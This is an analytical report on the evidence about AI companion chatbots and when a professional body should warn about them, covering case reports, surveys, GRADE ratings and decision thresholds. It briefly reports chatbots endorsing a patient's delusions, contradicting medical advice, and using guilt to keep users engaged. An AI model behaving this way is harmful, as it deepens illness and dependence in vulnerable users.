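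A case report can't establish that a chatbot caused an illness, but it can establish how the chatbot behaved. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) includes excerpts from the chatbot conversations of a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of worsening behaviour. The chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, which is dangerous even without a comparison group to measure the effect. But the man's psychosis was drug-induced, so the chatbot may not have started it.

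It can be hard to tell whether heavy chatbot use worsens a person's illness or results from it. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already had psychosis when he began spending most evenings with a chatbot. After six weeks on medication, he had improved little. The chatbot may have hindered his recovery, or he may have withdrawn into it because he was not recovering.

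In 2023, the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might worsen delusions. He and colleagues in Denmark later looked for such cases in the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients from September 2022 to June 2025. PsyPost reports that they searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have made the illness worse in 38 patients, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

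Thirty-eight of 54,000 patients is about 7 in 10,000, but the true rate at which chatbots harm psychiatric patients could be much higher, because staff record chatbot use only if it comes up, and a note that named only Replika would not have matched the search. The true rate could also be lower, because some of the 38 would have got worse anyway. The notes also did not show how many of the 54,000 used chatbots. Healthcare in Europe quotes Østergaard as calling the cases "the tip of the iceberg", but he also thinks that part of the rise in cases over time reflects greater awareness among staff.

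An invented example shows why a comparison group matters. Suppose 2 in every 10,000 adults develop psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use chatbots. Among 100 million users there would be 20,000 new cases a year, and many of those people would tell a chatbot about their delusions. A journalist could collect hundreds of alarming transcripts even if chatbots had caused none of the illnesses. Now suppose the rate is 3 in 10,000 among users and 2 in 10,000 among otherwise similar non-users. Chatbots might then account for 10,000 cases a year. The transcripts could look the same in both situations, so researchers can distinguish them only by comparing the rates among users and non-users.

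Diel and colleagues report that OpenAI estimated in 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users, or more than a million people, showed signs of severe distress such as suicidal thoughts. Software identified these users, and nobody outside the company has checked the results. Even a small error rate matters when few users are in crisis. If 1 user in 1,000 were in crisis and the software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of the rest, about half the people it flagged would not be in crisis. It would also miss anyone who hid their distress. But even if the true number is half of OpenAI's estimate, hundreds of thousands of people in crisis are talking to ChatGPT, which is a strong reason to care how it responds to them, whether or not it contributed to their crisis.

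Tests with simulated patients give some idea of how chatbots respond. According to Diel and colleagues, chatbots typically give adequate safety information when asked about suicide, but they misjudge the severity of some cases and answer inconsistently. Such tests can show that a dangerous reply is possible, but not how often real users receive one or what they do next.

Several families have sued AI companies over suicides. A lawsuit can make public chat logs and internal documents that researchers would not otherwise see. But a complaint is one side's account, and lawyers choose the cases with the clearest victims and the worst transcripts. Until a court has tested the claims, a panel can use a complaint to decide what to investigate, but not to estimate risk.

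Reports of benefit need the same caution as reports of harm. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% said the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. It may have saved some of their lives, but others might have recovered without it, and the survey could not include anyone who had died.

*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) compares changes in the Reddit posts of Replika users with changes in the posts of three other groups. The Replika users' posts came to contain more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes the study as among the first causal, long-term examinations of the subject. But Replika may not have caused the change. Many of the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or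 a break-up, any of which could make a person's posts sadder with or without Replika. It is difficult to find a comparison group going through similar troubles at the same time.

### What clinicians can and cannot report

Associations can also survey their own members. In April 2026 the American Psychological Association invited more than 22,000 licensed psychologists to take a survey, and 1,242 responded. The association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that 36% said patients were developing some dependence on a chatbot, and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. Psychologists reported benefits more often. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% had noticed patients feeling supported or validated, and 41% said patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping.

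These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients. A survey of 100 psychologists with 40 patients each would cover 4,000 patients. If 15 of the psychologists each had one patient whom a chatbot seemed to have made delusional, the survey result would be 15%, but fewer than 4 in 1,000 patients would be affected. A journalist who wrote that 15% of patients became delusional would overstate the rate by a factor of 40.

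The other difficulty is the low response rate. The association invited a random sample of psychologists, but more than nine in ten did not answer. The usual margin of error for the 1,242 who did is under three percentage points, but it does not account for differences between those who replied and those who didn't. Psychologists who had seen a worrying case, or who felt strongly about AI, may have been more willing to reply. The British Psychological Society's poll had only 197 practitioners. Even if they had been a perfect random sample, a result of 50% would have had a margin of error of about seven points.

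Both surveys also leave out people who never see a psychologist, including those a chatbot has helped enough that they never looked for one. Some questions asked for opinions about what could happen. For example, 97% of American respondents thought chatbots may inadvertently reinforce harmful behaviour or delusions, which shows agreement within the profession but adds nothing to what the case reports had established.

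### How certain the evidence is

The evidence for most outcomes is of low or very low certainty under GRADE. These ratings involve judgement, and another panel might rate several outcomes one level higher or lower.

| Outcome | Direction | Certainty | People studied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness just after a chat | Falls | Low | Paid adult volunteers with custom-made chatbots | Repeat trials with commercial companions |
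| Loneliness over two to four weeks | Little or no average change | Low | Students and adult volunteers | Isolated and older people; heavy users |
| Loneliness and well-being over a year | Possibly slightly worse with continued use | Very low | Adults in Western countries | Repeated measures of both chatbot use and human contact |
| Attachment to a warmer chatbot | Rises | Moderate | British adults | Repeat trials with other models |
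| Emotional dependence | Possibly rises | Very low | Mostly users answering one-off surveys | An agreed measure that includes harm to daily life |
| Depression and anxiety with a warmer chatbot | No clear average change over four weeks | Low | British adults | People with a diagnosis; a group without a chatbot |
| Depression with a therapy chatbot | Falls | Low or very low | Mostly adults with symptoms | Comparison with other help; longer follow-up |
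| Delusions | Possibly worse in people with severe mental illness | Very low | Psychiatric patients and single cases | Rates among similar patients who do not use chatbots |
| Self-harm and suicide | Unknown | Very low | Single cases and forum users | Rates among similar non-users |
| Minors' social development | Unknown | No studies to rate | None | Studies that follow children for years |

The attachment result loses one level of certainty because it comes from a single model that the researchers altered for the study. The four-week result for depression and anxiety loses two levels because the trial compared one chatbot with another and enrolled ordinary adults, few of whom resemble the patients clinicians worry about. The evidence on delusions starts at low certainty because it is observational, and drops further because nobody knows how the reported cases compare with unreported cases.

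A very low rating for the evidence on suicide means that a panel cannot say whether companions cause deaths, prevent them or do both. Such a rating does not mean that the danger is small. "Little or no average change" in loneliness is also compatible with large increases or decreases for a few people.

### How long a finding lasts

Researchers publish more slowly than companies release new models. De Freitas and colleagues used a version of GPT-3 for their first experiment in 2023 and a version of GPT-4 for their second a year later. Fang and colleagues tested GPT-4o. Kirk and colleagues chose a model far smaller than the leading ones because they needed access to its internal activity. Newer models have since overtaken all four. Under GRADE, evidence from older models counts as indirect, and it becomes more indirect with time even if nobody finds a flaw in the original study.

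Product updates can cause older findings to overstate or understate the current risks of AI companions. OpenAI added protections for vulnerable users in October 2025, although Diel and colleagues report that early independent tests still found risks. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behaviour rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. Companies can also change their products during a study. Zhang and colleagues collected their data between September 2024 and May 2026 without access to Character.AI's records, so they could not tell whether people in their second survey were using much the same chatbot as in the first.

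Findings that depend mostly on people, such as the tendency of lonely people to seek out chatbots, should outlast these changes best. Findings about how a chatbot replies to a suicidal message should last least well, because the reply depends on the version and can change overnight. Findings about a measurable feature lie in between, because researchers can score a new model for the same feature. Kirk and colleagues estimated that the typical model of 2025 scored about 0.28 on their scale of warmth, and people in their trial became most attached at 0.5. If the relationship holds for newer models, a modest further increase in warmth would bring ordinary chatbots to that level.

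## Deciding whether the evidence justifies a warning

The evidence on most effects of AI companions is of low or very low certainty. These ratings describe only how well researchers know an effect, so a professional body cannot rely on them alone to decide whether to warn. The decision also depends on what people would lose if the body warned or stayed silent by mistake. A body's evidence threshold is the amount of evidence it requires before taking a given action. A sensible threshold is far lower for asking universities to study a product than for telling millions of people to stop using it.

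### Matching the evidence to the action

In *The Environment and Disease*, the statistician Austin Bradford Hill (1965) described nine features of a statistical link that make it more likely to be causal, such as its strength and whether different researchers have found it in different places. Students have long learned these as a checklist, although Hill denied that any hard-and-fast rules were possible. His last page, which fewer people remember, discusses when to act. He thought scientists should judge evidence on its merits, regardless of the consequences, but accepted that people who have to act will apply "differential standards before we convict", depending on those consequences.

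Hill required stronger evidence when a measure would place a greater burden on the people who had to change. He might restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, and replace a workplace oil that probably causes cancer on fair evidence. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel they disliked at home, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar they enjoyed. He applied this strictest standard to smoking even though his own research had linked it to lung cancer.

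Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that epidemiologists recite the nine features and overlook this page. They also think Hill chose his first example badly. He assumed that restricting a drug for morning sickness would do no great harm if the suspicion proved wrong, since "the good lady" would survive. Bendectin, a popular morning sickness drug, later left the market, and pregnant women went without it until it was eventually rehabilitated. People easily underestimate the harm a precaution does when it falls on someone else. A psychologist with a busy social life may likewise assume that a lonely person loses nothing by deleting Replika.

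Hill also separated the numbers that help establish a cause from those that show how much is at stake. Among doctors, the yearly death rate from lung cancer was 0.07 per 1,000 for those who did not smoke and 2.27 per 1,000 for those who smoked at least 25 cigarettes a day. A rate 32 times as high is hard to explain unless smoking causes cancer, but the number of lives at stake depends on the difference, 2.2 deaths per 1,000. So a panel that reads that a chatbot habit "doubles the risk" still needs to know how common the bad outcome was to begin with.

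Hill did not insist on knowing how a cause worked. Among about 1,000 workers and pensioners of the South Wales nickel refineries, 16 died of lung cancer in ten years, compared with one expected from national rates. He accepted this and a similar excess of nasal cancer as proof of a grave hazard, although nobody had identified the substance responsible. Researchers have a believable mechanism by which chatbots could contribute to delusions, but they have no expected number of cases to compare with the number reported.

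### Precaution and its critics

Waiting for very strong evidence can be disastrous. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved a causal link. By the time scientists had established one, as they did between asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. The precautionary principle is meant to avoid repeating that mistake.

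In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) quotes a weaker and a stronger version of the principle. The weaker one comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992, in which governments agreed that scientific uncertainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when damage might be serious or irreversible. The stronger one comes from the Wingspread Declaration, issued in 1998 by a group of scientists, officials and activists, which places the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Murthy's position that nobody had shown social media to be "sufficiently safe" is close to the Wingspread version.

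Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. Applied to companion chatbots, the principle would require a warning because the chatbots might isolate people, but it would also forbid one because a warning might isolate people who have no one else to talk to. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to offer guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind.

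*Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes the philosopher Daniel Steel's reply. He treats the precautionary principle as a template in which the user must specify the harm, how much is known about it and the precaution. The resulting rule must not also recommend against its own precaution, and it must favour less burdensome precautions. Suggesting that parents ask which chatbots their child uses easily passes both tests, but telling everyone to stop using companions because they might isolate people may fail the first.

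The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out a procedure for applying precaution. Decision-makers start with as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. They then compare the benefits and drawbacks of acting with those of not acting, keep any measure proportionate and consistent with how they treat similar risks, and review it as the science develops. The measure can be anything from a research project or a recommendation to a binding law, and sometimes the right decision is not to act. To be consistent, a warning about apps sold as virtual boyfriends would also have to cover general-purpose chatbots that play the same role on request.

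The Commission's procedure allows regulators to make a producer supply the missing evidence, but only case by case. In most cases European consumers must show that a product is dangerous, and EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle* lists medicines, pesticides and food additives as the exceptions. A regulator that shifts the burden of proof can keep a product off the market until the company has done the research. A professional body can't do this, so if it treated every unproven product as unsafe, it could only issue more warnings.

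Phillips and Goodman make the more basic objection that both the usual approach to regulation and the precautionary one base decisions on what people do not know. Regulators often fail to act until someone has proved harm, while precautionary rules typically restrict a product until someone has proved it harmless. Phillips and Goodman would have officials use the knowledge they have, so that they could ban an easily replaced chemical with a 50-50 chance of being hazardous without waiting for more certainty.

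### Strong advice on weak evidence

Guideline panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* explains that a strong recommendation implies that all or almost all fully informed people would make the same choice. A weak or conditional one implies that most would, but that a minority with different values would not. To decide the strength, panels consider the certainty of the evidence, the balance of good and bad effects, how much people's values vary, and cost.

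Usually the two ratings go together. Under *Core GRADE 7*, a 2025 article in the *BMJ*, panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is moderate or high, and low certainty leads to conditional advice in "all but special circumstances". The GRADE handbook lists five such circumstances:

1. Weak evidence suggests a benefit when someone's life is in danger, as with plasma for a patient on blood thinners who is bleeding into the brain.
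2. Weak evidence suggests a benefit, but strong evidence shows harm or very high cost. Panels can advise firmly against whole-body scans for cancer on this basis.
3. Weak evidence suggests that two treatments work equally well, and strong evidence shows that one does less harm.
4. Strong evidence shows that two treatments work equally well, and weak evidence suggests that one is harmful, as with certain blood-pressure drugs in pregnancy.
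5. Strong evidence shows a modest benefit, and weak evidence suggests a possible catastrophe. The example is testosterone for men who have prostate cancer or are at risk of it.

What these cases have in common is that the panel would feel little regret if later research proved its advice wrong.

The fifth case is the closest to a warning about AI companions. It would not apply as the handbook words it, because the evidence that companions benefit anyone is itself weak. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* words the exception more broadly, so that the certainty of the benefit doesn't matter. The broader version makes more sense, since a doubtful benefit is no reason to accept a possible catastrophe. But it is also easier to abuse, because someone can imagine a catastrophe for almost any product.

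Panels already apply the rules for strong recommendations loosely. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines and found that 96 of their 151 strong recommendations rested on evidence of low or very low certainty, or on no studies at all. Among those 96, Chong and colleagues could match about seven in ten of the ones with some evidence to one of the five cases, but none to the case of possible catastrophe. No guideline had named an exception to justify its advice. Earlier research suggests that panels worry that readers will ignore conditional advice. There is some basis for this worry, because the World Health Organization's strong recommendations have been adopted more often than its conditional ones.

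An association that wants parents to listen will also be tempted to give firm advice on weak evidence. If it does, it should name the exception it relies on and explain why it would have little to regret. It can instead decline to make a recommendation. But GRADE encourages panels to offer qualified advice even when they are uncomfortable with the evidence, because clinicians and patients still have to decide and will rarely study the question as thoroughly as the panel.

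GRADE was designed mainly for treatments, where a doctor and a patient can discuss whether the advice fits. It does not account for the fact that a public health advisory also reaches people whom it does not fit, who may follow it anyway. The association therefore needs evidence about the effects of the warning as well as those of the chatbot.

### Minimum viable evidence

*Fixing the science of digital technology harms* (Orben and Matias, 2025) begins with the 2017 suicide of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old in London. A coroner's inquest found that the negative effects of online content had contributed to her death, yet scientists were still debating whether and how such technologies cause harm. According to the University of Cambridge's summary of the paper's argument, companies release products to millions of people and leave independent researchers to study the harms with little money or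 data. The research arrives late, so governments lack the evidence to regulate, and companies then have even less reason to pay for safety research.

Orben and Matias propose a standard they call "minimum viable evidence". Researchers and policymakers would agree on how much evidence of harm they need before testing ways to reduce it, and would run those tests while other researchers were still investigating the harm. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set the threshold. If a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests, the threshold would fall.

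This threshold is meant for testing interventions, and much of its appeal depends on that use. Suppose researchers want to know whether a reminder to take a break helps heavy users of a companion app. They can show it to a few thousand people chosen at random, compare them with the rest, and stop if it backfires. They learn something even if the suspected harm does not exist. A public warning reaches everyone at once, so it leaves no comparison group, and it is hard to withdraw. The American Psychological Association took 15 years to tell the public plainly that its statements on video games did not explain violence.

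The lower threshold for obstructive companies is also harder to justify for warnings than for trials. A company that has to allow a trial it would rather avoid bears most of the burden itself, whereas an association's warning against a chatbot mainly burdens the chatbot's users. Suppose one company shares its data and another refuses. If the association needs less evidence to warn about the second, that company's users may give up the safer chatbot. The refusal is some evidence of danger, because a company with bad results has more reason to hide them, but companies also withhold data to protect privacy or trade secrets.

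When companies withhold data, an association should not treat the gap as a sign of safety. It can name the companies that have refused access to independent researchers. It can verify these refusals, and publishing them would be useful to parents and embarrassing for the companies. It can also apply minimum viable evidence to its own warning by testing a draft with a few hundred families. A test needs much less justification than publication, and it would show whether the intended readers understood the warning.

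Orben and Matias also suggest registries where the public can report harms. Consumer Reports' *Bad If True* explains how one might work. Early reports of severe incidents would go on a public list of possible harms, and items would move up, down or off it as evidence came in. Scientists could use the list to choose what to study, and companies would have notice of a problem before anyone had confirmed it. A professional association could keep a similar list of its members' reports. The main danger is that journalists would treat every entry as a finding, so each one would need a clear label such as "reported, not confirmed".

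### A threshold for warning

Hill's examples, GRADE's talk of regret and the Commission's demand for proportion all involve comparing two possible mistakes. A little algebra makes the comparison explicit. Let *p* be the probability that using the product is harmful. Let *H* be the gain from warning if it is harmful, and *C* the loss from warning if it is not, measured in the same units. The expected gain from a warning is *p* × *H*. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The association should warn when the gain is larger:

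*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to *p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

The numbers in the rest of this section are illustrative, not estimates for any real product. If *H* is four times *C*, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so the association should sometimes warn about a product that is probably harmless. If *H* equals *C*, the threshold is 50%. If *C* is twice *H*, it is 67%. Hill's morning-sickness drug has a low threshold, provided that *C* really is small, and his household fuel has a high one.

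Whether or not the product is harmful, a warning worries parents and uses up attention they might have given to other advice. If *K* stands for such drawbacks, the threshold becomes (*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *H*). With *H* at 4, *C* at 1 and *K* at 0.5, the threshold rises from 20% to 30%. *K* matters most when little is at stake either way. If *H* and *C* are both 1, the same *K* raises the threshold from 50% to 75%, but if both are 10, it rises only to 52.5%.

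GRADE ratings do not give a value for *p*, so a panel could ask each member to write down an estimate privately and then compare the estimates. If the threshold for a warning is 20% and the estimates range from 30% to 70%, the members should agree to warn even though they disagree about the science. If the estimates range from 5% to 40%, the decision depends on which estimates are right, and better research would be particularly valuable.

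Doctors make a similar choice when they decide whether to order a test. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, calculate two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treats without further tests if it is above the upper one, and tests first if it is in between. Calling for research is like ordering a test, but a study of children's friendships takes years rather than the hours a blood test takes, and children keep using AI companions in the meantime. An association whose evidence falls in the middle range may therefore have to give modest interim advice while it waits for the results.

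### When the wrong people listen

The simple formula treats all users alike, but a chatbot may harm a minority and suit everyone else, and the two groups may respond differently to a warning. Casual users can give up a companion without much trouble, while those who depend on it may read the warning and keep using it.

Suppose that 10% of users are at risk. Each at-risk user who heeds a warning gains 4 units (*H*), and each other user who heeds it loses 1 (*C*). A general warning persuades 5% of those at risk and 15% of the rest. A targeted warning, which describes the people, product features or habits of concern, persuades 20% of those at risk and 2% of the rest. Among 1,000 users, of whom 100 are at risk, the results would be:

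| Warning | At-risk users who heed it | Gain | Other users who heed it | Loss | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5 of 100 | 20 | 135 of 900 | 135 | −115 |
| Targeted | 20 of 100 | 80 | 18 of 900 | 18 | +62 |

For the same product and harm, the general warning produces a gain of 0.02 and a loss of 0.135 per user, while the targeted warning produces a gain of 0.08 and a loss of 0.018. If at-risk users and other users were equally responsive, a warning would break even with 20% of users at risk, as in the simple formula. With the responses in the table, the general warning breaks even when 43% of users are at risk, and the targeted warning when 2.4% are.

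This calculation assumes that the product harms the at-risk group, which the association may not know. If the probability that it harms these users is *p*, the targeted warning is worthwhile when *p* is above 38%. The general warning does more harm than good even when *p* is 100%, because of who responds to it, so more research on the harm could not justify issuing it.

The general warning would do more good than harm if each at-risk user who stopped gained more than 27 units instead of 4, which is possible if some of them would otherwise have died. With the targeted warning, the loss to other users would outweigh the gain if fewer than 4.5% of people at risk heeded it, which could happen if they do not recognise themselves in the description. Few people in a delusional state, for example, would respond to advice addressed to "people with delusions", so that warning should go to their families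 and doctors.

For AI companions, panels would have to estimate nearly every input:

| Input | What is known | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users at risk | Rough counts of users; inconsistent measures of dependence | Rates of serious harm among users and similar non-users |
| Gain when an at-risk user heeds the warning | Almost nothing | What happens to at-risk users who stop or cut down |
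| Loss when another user heeds it | Companions relieve loneliness briefly; little average change over weeks | What isolated people do instead, and how they fare |
| Response of each group | Research on other kinds of warning | Tests of the actual wording on the actual readers |

A panel that wrote down its guesses could still be wrong, but it would have to admit, for example, that it was assuming people lose nothing when they stop using an AI companion. A critic could then dispute that assumption directly instead of accusing the whole panel of alarmism.

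### A ladder of actions

An association has more options than a public warning or silence. It can ask for research, write to clinicians, warn a particular group, warn the public or ask for restrictions. The later actions in this list usually place a greater burden on other people, so they usually need more evidence.

| Action | Evidence needed | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Research call | A plausible harm, or several credible reports, and a study that could settle the question | Money and time diverted from other research |
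| Notice to clinicians | Detailed cases that show what to look for, even without a known rate | Extra questions in appointments; some false suspicion |
| Targeted warning | Reason to believe that harm to a defined group, or from a defined feature or habit, exceeds the threshold, and that the right people will respond | Loss to members of the group whom the product was helping |
| General warning | Good evidence of harm to typical users, or of very severe harm to people whom nobody can identify in advance | Loss to everyone who stops needlessly; less trust in the next warning |
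| Call for restriction | Usually moderate or high certainty of harm, and evidence that the restriction would reduce it | Loss to people who had no choice; rules that are slow to repeal |

A panel calling for more research can apply GRADE's conditions for advising that a treatment be used only in research. The existing evidence should be insufficient, and further research should have a good chance of reducing the uncertainty and be worth its cost. The panel should also specify the research questions and the outcomes to measure. Saying only that "more research is needed" meets none of these conditions. A panel could start by calling for a study that follows 12-year-olds for four years and asks classmates about the participants' friendships.

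The order of the ladder can change, because some restrictions would burden users so little that they need less evidence than a general warning. For example, a companion app that stopped making people feel guilty for saying goodbye would lose some engagement, but it is hard to see how its users would be worse off. The evidence needed depends more on the burden on the people affected than on whether an action counts as a warning or a rule.

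A severe harm raises *H* and so lowers the threshold, but the panel must also consider how many people suffer it. A harm that affects one user in 100,000 would have to be 10,000 times as bad as one that affects one in ten for the total harm to be equal. Many people would consider a death 10,000 times as bad as a few bad evenings, but not 10,000 times as bad as a year of depression.

If the harm may be permanent, the association has more reason to act early. It should also consider whether users can reverse the effects of following its advice. Someone who deletes a companion may lose years of conversations, while someone who takes a two-week break can go back. The break has a smaller *C*, so an association can recommend it on weaker evidence.

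Children are less able than adults to judge a product, and they have longer to live with any lasting damage. *Observational Evidence of For-Profit Delivery and Inferior Nursing Home Care* makes a similar argument for old people in care, treating their vulnerability as a reason to act before the evidence is conclusive. But vulnerable people may also have fewer sources of help. A teenager often cannot see a counsellor without telling a parent, which may be what she is trying to avoid.

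Good alternatives reduce *C*, the loss from a mistaken warning, as long as people can reach them. Advice to see a therapist instead doesn't help someone who faces a six-month waiting list. If an association arranged a helpline or a peer-support scheme before issuing a warning, it would lower *C* and could justify acting on less evidence.

### Romantic companions and minors

There is almost no direct evidence on minors who use romantic companions. A general worry about chatbots is that they give children less practice with real people. This worry applies especially to a simulated partner that never refuses, but nobody has tested it.

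Even so, the threshold is probably low. Early experience of relationships may have lasting effects, so *H* could be large. A warning against romantic role-play would leave teenagers free to use chatbots for homework, stories or advice, so *C* seems fairly small. If *H* were nine times *C*, the threshold would be 10%. A panel member might object that a shy or gay teenager could use a simulated relationship to practise expressing feelings that aren't safe to express at home. If that member set *H* at 4 and *C* at 3, the threshold would be 43%. The panel should record this disagreement, because the evidence won't settle it soon.

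The present evidence seems to justify a targeted warning to parents and teenagers about romantic chatbots. If later research finds the chatbots harmless, some teenagers will have missed a pastime and a few will have missed some comfort, which is a fairly small loss. The warning also fits the broader wording of GRADE's exception for possible catastrophe if the panel regards lasting damage to a child as catastrophic. The association should describe the advice as precautionary because it has no basis for telling parents that romantic chatbots damage social development.

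Part of the case for a warning is ethical and does not depend on measured harm. Many parents would object to a company simulating a sexual relationship with their 13-year-old even if the child seemed well afterwards. An association may share that objection, but it should present it as an ethical judgement, since psychologists have no special authority on such questions.

The warning could still do harm if parents took it as a reason to ban every chatbot. A teenager who had been asking one how to cope with panic attacks would then lose that help because of a warning about something else. The text therefore has to specify that the warning is about romantic or sexual role-play and does not cover other uses. The same reasoning supports asking companies not to offer this feature to users they know to be minors. A law that made every adult prove their age would burden millions of other people and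 needs a separate justification.

### Lonely adults

There is more evidence on lonely adults, and it supports a warning less strongly. Talking to a companion relieves their loneliness only briefly, and the average effect over longer periods looks so small that panel members could reasonably disagree about whether it is good or bad.

When both *H* and *C* are small, *K* matters more. A warning that frightens people and uses up their attention is unlikely to be worthwhile if it prevents only a tiny average harm. For some people, though, *C* isn't small. A housebound man of 80 might lose the only conversation he has on most days. If he would lose twice as much by stopping as he might gain, the association would need to be at least 67% sure that his chatbot was harmful before advising him to give it up, and no current study comes close to justifying that much confidence.

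Adults also differ in what they want. Two people may both understand the evidence, yet one may regard an artificial friend as a humiliating substitute and the other as a harmless comfort. Under GRADE, a panel can sensibly limit its recommendation to a discussion when people would react very differently to the same trade-off. An association can offer most lonely adults roughly the same, together with a suggestion to keep up contact with other people.

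A targeted warning could still address habits rather than loneliness itself. It might advise people to cut down or seek help if they are losing sleep, cancelling plans in order to chat, or trying and failing to stop. People can notice these signs without a diagnosis, and those who recognise none of them have no reason to give up a companion. The evidence that such habits lead to lasting harm is weak, but the advice carries little risk because someone who tries a break and feels worse can go back.

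Clinicians need a separate notice, because a lonely patient may also be depressed or psychotic. They can ask about chatbots the way they ask about alcohol, and suggest an alternative that suits the patient. For depression or anxiety, that might include a chatbot built for treatment. *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* cites a meta-analysis of 39 trials in which AI chatbots reduced symptoms by about 0.3 standard deviations. For someone with a history of psychosis, documented cases of chatbots endorsing delusions justify closer questions and, where possible, a conversation with the family.

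The most useful study an association could call for would be a trial among isolated older people that compares a companion chatbot with regular phone calls from a volunteer and with no new help. If the calls worked well for people who rarely leave home, and there were enough volunteers to make them, people would lose much less by being advised against using a chatbot. If the chatbot worked better than no new help and there were too few volunteers, an association would have good reason not to discourage its use.

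## Choosing the authors, managing conflicts of interest and planning revision

A panel deciding whether to warn about AI companions has to guess at so much that the choice of its members can affect the advisory as much as the choice of studies. Clinical guideline writers have spent years developing rules for choosing panels, handling conflicts of interest and keeping advice up to date. An association can adopt most of these rules for an advisory, but it has to apply a few of them faster.

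### Fitting guideline rules into four months

The best-known American rules come from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), published by the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine. The report sets eight standards on subjects including transparency, panel membership, systematic reviews and updating. The Institute's committee considered all eight essential, according to MAGICapp's *From the 2011 IOM Report*, but American Medical News (2012) reported that fewer than half of guidelines met most of them.

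The World Health Organization (WHO) often takes a year or two to produce a standard guideline, but it has a faster procedure for emergencies, called rapid advice, which normally takes one to three months. WHO tried out an early version in 2006, when governments wanted to know which drugs to use against H5N1 bird flu. Assembling a team to summarise the evidence took a month, and the team then spent five weeks preparing the summaries and drafting the recommendations. The panel met for two days, and a manuscript was ready ten days later. The whole process took eleven weeks, and an association could save about a month of that by agreeing terms with a review team in advance.

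The times below are rough estimates for an association that already has staff and money for the work.

| Step | Faster option | Slower option |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | Staff and the chair draft it: 1 week | Public consultation on the scope: 2 months |
| Appoint the panel and check interests | Direct invitations: 3 weeks | Open call for nominations: 3 months |
| Review the evidence | Rapid review, or an update of an existing one: 8 weeks | Full systematic review: a year or more |
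| Agree the advice and record dissent | One two-day meeting, then drafting: 2 weeks | Several meetings: 3 to 6 months |
| Seek outside review | About ten chosen reviewers: 2 weeks | Public comment: 2 to 3 months |
| Approve and publish | A committee with delegated authority: 1 week | The next full council meeting: up to 6 months |

The faster options add up to 17 weeks, and the slower ones to about two years or more. An association that needs an advisory within months has to give up the full systematic review and the long consultation. It doesn't need to relax the rules on conflicts of interest to save time, because members can fill in a form in an hour.

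Some bodies work faster still. On 29 January 2026 a WHO collaborating centre in Delft held an online workshop on AI and mental health for more than 30 specialists, and WHO published the outcome 50 days later. Mondai's *Towards Responsible AI for Mental Health & Well-being* summarises the recommendations, which cover all generative AI, not only products meant for mental health. A workshop like this can support a call for research, but it is a weak basis for a public warning because it shows what the invited experts think, and other experts might disagree.

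### Defining the question and appointing the panel

The panel's question should specify the users, the product or feature, the alternative and the outcomes, because "Are AI companions harmful?" is too vague to answer. An association might ask whether it should advise parents of 13- to 17-year-olds against romantic role-play with chatbots, given the possible effects on friendships, distress and sexual exploitation. A narrow question also makes the search for studies quicker. But if staff ask only about harms, the reviewers won't find evidence of benefits, and the panel won't be able to estimate what users would lose by following the advice.

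The Institute of Medicine recommends a balanced panel of clinicians, experts in research methods and people whom the guideline will affect. It also recommends involving a patient and a patient advocate or consumer representative, at least when the panel frames its questions and reviews the draft. For AI companions, the panel should include someone who uses one happily as well as, for example, the parent of a child who came to harm. Contented users will be harder to find because they have little reason to organise.

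A panel of 12 might consist of two experts in research methods, three researchers who disagree with one another, three clinicians from different professions, two users or parents, someone who knows how chatbots are built, and an independent chair. If the association's members hold only half the seats, outsiders will more readily believe that the panel could have decided against the members' interests.

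### Four kinds of interest

*Guidelines International Network*, by Schünemann, Al-Ansary and Forland, sets out principles for the network of that name, a group of organisations that write guidelines. It quotes a broad definition of a conflict of interest: one exists if an independent observer might reasonably question whether personal gain motivates someone's professional decisions. The gain can be money, but also academic advancement, income from clinical work or standing in the community. Almost everyone who knows much about AI companions has an interest of this kind. According to the limbic's *9 principles for managing conflicts of interest*, the network accepts that guideline developers cannot always avoid conflicts and emphasises managing them fairly and openly.

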